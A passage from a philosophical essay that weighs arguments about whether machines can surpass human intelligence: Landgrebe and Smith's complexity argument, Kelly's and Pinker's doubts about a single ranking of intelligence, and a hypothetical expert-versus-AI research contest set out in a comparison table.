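3. A computer can only run mathematical models.
4. Therefore no computer can match or exceed human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex when its parts and the ways they affect one another keep changing, and the same situation never quite returns. A model that fits such a system's past may therefore fail to predict its future. A car engine is complicated but not complex in this sense, because its parts keep the same roles and engineers can predict how it will behave. Landgrebe and Smith accept that computers can beat people where the rules are fixed, as in chess.

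Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion follows only if a machine has to model the human system in order to match it. AlphaGo Zero had no model of any player's brain, yet it beat programs that had beaten the best human Go players. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that Go is a closed game, and that nobody knows how to build general intelligence without such a model. But not knowing how is a weaker obstacle than mathematical impossibility, and evolution had no model of intelligence either. Landgrebe and Smith could add that evolution produced a living system, not a computer program. Chalmers, whose argument doesn't require AI to be a computational system, would then ask why people could not build some other kind of machine.

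The second premise is also less damaging than it looks. Weather models produce realistic storms even though no meteorologist can predict whether it will rain on a given street in three months. Likewise, copying a brain closely enough for Chalmers's purposes requires reproducing the kind of thing a person does, not predicting what a particular person will say next Tuesday. The computer scientist William Rapaport argued similarly in 2024 that Landgrebe and Smith had shown at most that current mathematics can't produce perfect models, and that AI may not need perfect ones.

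Current results count against part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument. They argued in the first edition of their book, in 2022, that machines would not master human language, and within three years judges were picking GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked real people. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly say that passing as human in a short typed chat is far from mastering conversation. The proofs of 2026 are less of a problem for them, because Lean's rules are as fixed as those of chess. They would predict the failure of the research agents, which had no such rules to check their work against. Their argument is therefore more convincing as a forecast that machines will keep struggling with open-ended work than as a proof that machines can never do it.

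### Kevin Kelly and the single ranking

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, wrote in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which few people could do, but nobody would rank it above us in intelligence. Pinker similarly describes intelligence as a collection of gadgets for different problems, and calls it a fallacy to treat intelligence as a "boundless continuum of potency".

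Kelly is right that a machine that is better than humans at nine things and worse at a tenth can't be ranked against them unless somebody decides how much each thing counts. But if the machine is better at all ten, it ranks higher however they are weighted. Leike and Hutter's proof that no agent does best in every environment relies on environments designed to punish the agent's choices, so it doesn't apply to a list of things people actually do, such as diagnosing illness, designing bridges and teaching children. A machine could in principle be better than every human at everything on such a list, and "smarter than humans" would then be a natural description.

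The objection also doesn't defeat Chalmers's version with G and H, because that version compares systems on one ability at a time. To reject this version, Kelly would have to deny that any ability amplifies itself, or that increases in such an ability come with increases in others.

The abilities of current systems are as uneven as Kelly would expect. They have found proofs that mathematicians could not, but they have also produced research that was rejected. Pinker supported his view with a description of AI that has dated badly. He wrote that AI systems could handle only problems that needed no stepwise or abstract reasoning, but proofs consist mostly of such reasoning. His claim that they also needed an immediate and precise measure of success has held up better, since the Lean proof checker provides one.

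Kelly also says that no one can cure a disease just by thinking about it, and Pinker says that a system can learn about the world only as fast as events happen in it. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter who designed it. Such waits would slow down an intelligence explosion that depended on laboratory work, but not one that depended on mathematics or code. Machines could still overtake human experts, because the experts have to wait for the same trials and a machine that chose better experiments would need fewer of them.

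### A system that outperforms every expert

A hypothetical case shows where the positions disagree. A foundation gives the same questions in medicine, physics and economics, all chosen by people, to an AI system and to the best human teams in each field. They all get the same budget and laboratory staff, and ten years to work. Independent laboratories then repeat the experiments without knowing who proposed them. In every field, the system's answers hold up more often than those of any human team and are more useful.

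| Position | Is the system more intelligent than the experts? | Could it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-achievement definition | Yes, at research. The overall comparison depends on other tasks and their weights. | Yes |
| Chalmers | Yes, at research. It is AI+ only if it surpasses the most intelligent human overall. | Yes |
| Block | Perhaps, if its processing is rich enough. Nobody had the answers, so it can't have looked them up. | Yes |
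| Searle and Lerchner | No. A program only simulates research. | Yes |
| Fuchs | No. People solved the problems by using it. | Yes |
| Samuel | No. Its makers would have the higher order of understanding. | Only as a faster worker on lines people had laid down |
| Floridi | No. It is a very successful agent without intelligence. | Yes, in a suitable environment |
| Landgrebe and Smith | The question should never arise. | No, because medicine and economics study complex systems |
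| Kevin Kelly | It is better at research, and "more intelligent" adds nothing. | Yes, though experiments would set its pace |

Most people who answer "no" in the middle column would have to plan for this system just as those who answer "yes" would. A hospital would want the system's treatments, and a young scientist might reasonably wonder whether to choose another career. Of the positions in the table, only Landgrebe and Smith's gives a reason to expect that the system will never arrive, though Samuel's gives a reason to expect a less original machine.

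For some of these verdicts, it matters that people chose the questions, and how much it matters depends on how hard the questions were to formulate. Anyone can ask how to cure Alzheimer's disease, and asking contributes very little to the cure, but it took a great mathematician to formulate Riemann's question about the zeta function. If most of the foundation's questions were like the one about Alzheimer's, the system did nearly all the intellectual work. If most were like Riemann's, the experts still did something that nobody had shown the system could do. Weinbaum and Veitas, who think that general intelligence begins with forming the problem, would then say that the contest had left out the most important part.

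The foundation could find out by running the contest again and letting the system choose its own questions. A panel could compare them with the experts' questions after ten years, when it would be clearer which had been worth asking. If the system won that contest too, it would count as having another ability under the goal-achievement definition, but Searle would say that it had simulated curiosity.
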